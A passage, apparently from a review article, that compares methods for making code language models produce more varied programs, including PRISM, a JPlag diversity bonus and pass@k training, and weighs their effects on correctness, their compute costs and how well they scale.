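To measure variety, Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B assign each generated program to one of 39 types of algorithm. PRISM produced more types per problem than ordinary fine-tuning, and correctness tended to improve more on the problems where it produced more types. The labels are better evidence of algorithmic variety than the features used to select the training examples, because they measure something different from those features. But the correlation doesn't show that the extra algorithms caused the gains, and both findings depend on a small model labelling the programs correctly.

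Reinforcement learning may preserve some of the benefit. Xu and colleagues continued training both models with rewards for correct answers, then measured pass@64 on HumanEval and HumanEval+ at two temperatures. The ordinary model's score fell in all four cases, while PRISM's rose in three. PRISM's largest advantage was on HumanEval+ at temperature 0.7, where its score rose from 87.2% to 89.0% and the ordinary model's fell from 87.1% to 84.8%. PRISM also received noise during this stage, so its advantage may not come entirely from its starting point. Before this stage, the ordinary model led on HumanEval at temperature 0.7, by 93.7% to 93.0%, although Xu and colleagues write that PRISM started ahead in every case.

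### Where variety and correctness rise together

Of these methods, only the JPlag bonus has evidence of improving both diversity among correct programs and pass@1 on code. The gains were largest on short exercises and small or absent on competition problems with Olmo 3. Pass@k training also widened the range of correct programs, but it made a single suggestion less reliable on harder problems. Vector Policy Optimization improved search but also made a single suggestion less reliable.

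For the other two methods, it is unknown how much quality is lost for a given gain in variety. PRISM's main code results are the rates at which at least one of 64 or 256 attempts succeeds, which could rise even if a typical suggestion became worse. The CodeNet ratios measure how closely the spread of a model's programs matches that of human programs, whether or not the model's programs work.

All the code models in these experiments had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks required a single short program. One reason for this small scale is the amount of computation required. Le Bronnec and colleagues used about 15,000 GPU hours, and JPlag has to compare 496 pairs of programs in every group of 32.

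Larger models may also respond differently, because they will more often solve a training problem in all 32 attempts. In those cases, Walder and Karkhanis's method makes no update, and only the JPlag bonus guides the model. When Le Bronnec and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the diversity reward alone, diversity rose rapidly but the programs stopped working. A stronger model might avoid this, because it would still receive a correctness penalty as soon as some of its attempts failed. But a value of $\lambda$ that works for a small model could be too high for a large one, and Le Bronnec and colleagues needed different ranges even between MBPP and the competition problems.
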